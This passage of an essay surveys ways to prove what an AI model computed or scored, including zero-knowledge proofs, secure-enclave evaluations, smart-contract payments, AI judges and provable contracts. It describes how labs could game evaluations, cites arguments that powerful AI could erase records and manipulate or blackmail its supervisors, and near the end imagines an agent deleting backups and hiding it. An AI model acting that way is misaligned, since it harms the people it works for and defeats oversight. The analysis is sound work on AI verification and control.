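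Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Much of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a lab claims that multiplying tables A and B, each 10,000 by 10,000, gives table C. Computing C the ordinary way takes a trillion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, r, and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about 300 million. If C is wrong, the two answers will almost certainly differ, because the lab could not know r in advance.

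In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker never sees the model's weights or intermediate results. The lab first commits to both by hashing them, so it can't change them later. It then answers random checks on the intermediate results, with extra random numbers mixed in to hide the weights.

FlashProve's test model was Llama 4 Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter model that Pogorelec's figures describe. One H100, a powerful GPU, produced proofs at about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on ordinary processors. FlashProve is still much faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

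The customer no longer has to trust the lab or a chip maker, but must trust the cryptography and the program that checks the proof. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a rival system and points out some limits of FlashProve. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a text of up to 1,024 tokens. It does not check the random sampling usually used to pick words. Sable proves a whole reply, including the sampling, for 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. But Solberg tested it on models with only about 32 billion parameters, and its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

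Both systems also prove the computation of a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, while labs normally serve models that use rounded decimals. Small differences in rounding can change one word of the output and then all the text after it. Sable's copy of one model produced the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A lab must therefore either serve the copy or give its customers proofs about a slightly different model from the one they use.

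*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the copy by checking random samples of the calculation that the lab actually ran. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass, and lowering that limit to 10% makes proofs require about 6.6 times the resources. The main demonstration used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

Weaker checks may be good enough for a contract, because the customer can repeat them and the penalty can make up for missed cases. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a method that took milliseconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof. If a quick check caught a swapped reply only 5% of the time, a provider that swapped 200 checked replies would have about a 1 in 28,500 chance of never being caught.

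### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed combining proofs of a model's answers into a proof of its test result. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, add an order of events that stops the lab from preparing for the test:

1. The auditor fixes the scoring rule and the range of passing scores.
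2. The lab commits to its weights by publishing their fingerprint.
3. The auditor chooses the questions and sends them to the lab.
4. The lab runs the model, calculates the score and proves that the committed weights earned it.
5. The auditor checks the proof and the score.

If the second and third steps changed places, the lab could train the model on the questions before committing to it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the proof took 131 seconds and the check less than half a second. These timings cover only the main operations in the model, so a complete proof would take longer.

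FlashProve's figures suggest that a test of a much larger model might cost very little compared with a $10m order. Its one-token proofs suit multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would take about two and a half hours to prove the answers to 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each.

With this proof, a lab can still refuse to take a safety test, but it can't secretly turn a fail into a pass, because any score it reports must come from the model it committed to. The customer has to trust the auditor to choose sensible questions, and the auditor needs new questions for each test because the lab has seen the old ones.

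### Chips that sign a record

Secure hardware can keep the questions secret as well as the weights. The test runs in an enclave, a protected area of a chip that even the owner of the computer is not supposed to be able to read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions from the industry group MLCommons. Their system works as follows:

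1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing records. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the results.
3. The lab and the evaluator compare these hashes with the ones they get by building the same software from public code. They send nothing unless the hashes match.
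4. The lab sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs the test only after both sides have approved the code.
5. The evaluator receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

Either side can hide parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5%, far less than a zero-knowledge proof requires. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had written that such methods needed to be much more efficient before they could handle the most advanced models. An earlier trial had tested GPT-2, a 2019 model, on five rows of data.

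The parties have to trust the chip manufacturer to keep its keys safe and not to help the cloud company cheat. In the Gemini test, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators' protection depended on the chip makers' independence from Google. Song objects that secure hardware only moves trust to the manufacturer's keys, its built-in software and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from the way it runs. For an ordinary commercial dispute, trusting a chip maker still seems much better than trusting the lab, since the chip maker has little to gain from helping one customer cheat another.

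The same hardware can show that a model in use is the one that was tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype, tested with Llama 3.1, that publishes signed results in a public register so that users can check that the model they are using passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that confirming a match between the tested and deployed models would be feasible in one to four years, but said it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

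| What the parties can establish | System | Largest model shown | Cost | What they must still trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The provider swapped some requests | *API-TAIL* | 31 billion parameters | Under $0.16 and a few GPU minutes per audit | The auditor and its copy of the model |
| Two sets of weights are identical | FlashProve's fingerprint | 400 billion | 39 minutes per model | The hash function |
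| The fingerprinted model gave a reply | FlashProve | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time | The cryptography and the checking program |
| The fingerprinted model earned a score | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds, main operations only | The cryptography and the auditor's questions |
| A known program ran on agreed data | Double Blind Evals | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% extra computing | The chip makers and the enclave's software |

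The contract can name the checking program and make its result binding, as parties do with an expert's finding. An expert witness then only has to run the program, and the judge does not need to understand the mathematics.

### Paying without a court

The parties can also automate payment with a smart contract, which is a program, usually on a blockchain, that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. For the $10m order, the lab could deposit $7.5m in a smart contract that stores the model's fingerprint, the pass mark and the key needed to check the hardware's signature. The program would return the deposit to the lab after a signed pass or send it to the customer after a signed fail.

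The customer does not have to sue, and the lab cannot run out of money before it pays. But the lab loses the use of its deposit. If the lab could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, locking up $7.5m for a year costs it $375,000, more than a third of the $1m net gain from the safety work.

The program also needs a rule for when no result arrives. In Trask and colleagues' system, whoever launches the enclave can switch it off. If the lab launches it and gets its deposit back when there is no result, the lab can switch off any test it expects to fail. If the customer launches it and a missing result counts as a fail, the customer has a $7.5m incentive to switch it off. The program should therefore count a missing result against whoever controlled the enclave.

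A program of this kind can act on a signed score but cannot judge whether a long piece of work was done well. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an AI judge for markets in which AI agents hire one another. The judge would receive an agent's work and the contract's terms, and return a pass or a fail for the program to act on. An agent would also deposit a bond before a high-risk task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently.

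Like the expert panel that Microsoft and OpenAI planned, an AI judge can apply a standard too loose to write as a formula. It is also cheap enough for small disputes. Zendesk already uses a language model to help decide which conversations its customers pay for. Secure hardware could prove that the verdict came from the agreed judge, with the agreed instructions.

Cryptographic or hardware proof of what an AI judge did could not show that its verdict was right. Tomašev and colleagues say in a footnote that AI judges would need protection from manipulation, and that independent bodies should supply and strictly test them. A lab with a copy of the judge could try thousands of versions of its work until one passed. Keeping the judge secret would prevent that, but the lab would then have to accept a judge it had never tested.

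### Contracts that block an action

Omohundro's *Regulating AGI* proposes contracts that prevent harm instead of compensating victims afterwards. He argues that liability law will fail against very powerful AI systems because they could break into computers, erase records and hide who built them, leaving victims with nobody to sue. He also argues that human supervisors would be too slow, and that an AI system could manipulate or blackmail them.

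Omohundro's alternative is a provable contract, which states its rules in a formal mathematical language. Before an AI system can act, it must supply a proof that the action obeys the rules. A small program on secure hardware checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid, so nobody has to trust the AI system or know why it chose the action. The checker can be very simple even if the AI system is not, and he points to one that is 708 lines long.

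This is a good argument for rules such as "never send this file outside the company's network" or "never spend more than $10,000 a day". AI systems have become very good at writing formal proofs, so writing proofs is no longer the main obstacle. But somebody must first write the rules, and nobody knows how to define "do not sabotage this research" mathematically. Omohundro himself says that formalising each field's safety rules will take enormous effort, though he expects AI to help. He also says that the checking hardware must be secure. Tomašev and colleagues also say that the complexity of modern AI agents is a practical obstacle to formal verification.

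### A sound proof and a failed contract

Suppose the customer in the $10m order wants an AI agent to maintain its software. The contract returns the lab's deposit if the model refuses at least 95% of 1,000 dangerous requests. The lab commits to its weights, and the auditor then chooses the requests. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the model refused 970 of them, so the program returns the deposit.

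A month later, during a long task, the same model deletes the customer's backups and hides the deletion, and the customer loses $20m. The fingerprint still matches and the proof is still valid. The customer can't recover anything under the clause, because the lab promised a score and delivered it.

The test had little to do with the harm. Say that a model which will go on to behave badly fails it 5% of the time, and a model which will behave well fails it 3% of the time. The payment needed to make the lab do its safety work is then

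$0.6m / (0.08 × (0.05 − 0.03)) = $375m.

Cryptography has removed every error in reporting the score, and the payment still has to be 37 times the price of the order.

A lab can also test several versions of a model and offer proof only for one that passes. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading lab tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and then published the best one. If 27 unsafe versions each had an independent 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck, there would be a 75% chance that at least one passed. The contract should therefore specify one model's fingerprint before the test and make every failed attempt count.

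The customer might do better to ask for proof that the lab ran an agreed monitoring program on everything the agent did for the customer. Secure hardware can sign a record showing this. The lab could not then save money by quietly turning the monitor off, although the monitor might still miss the deleted backups.
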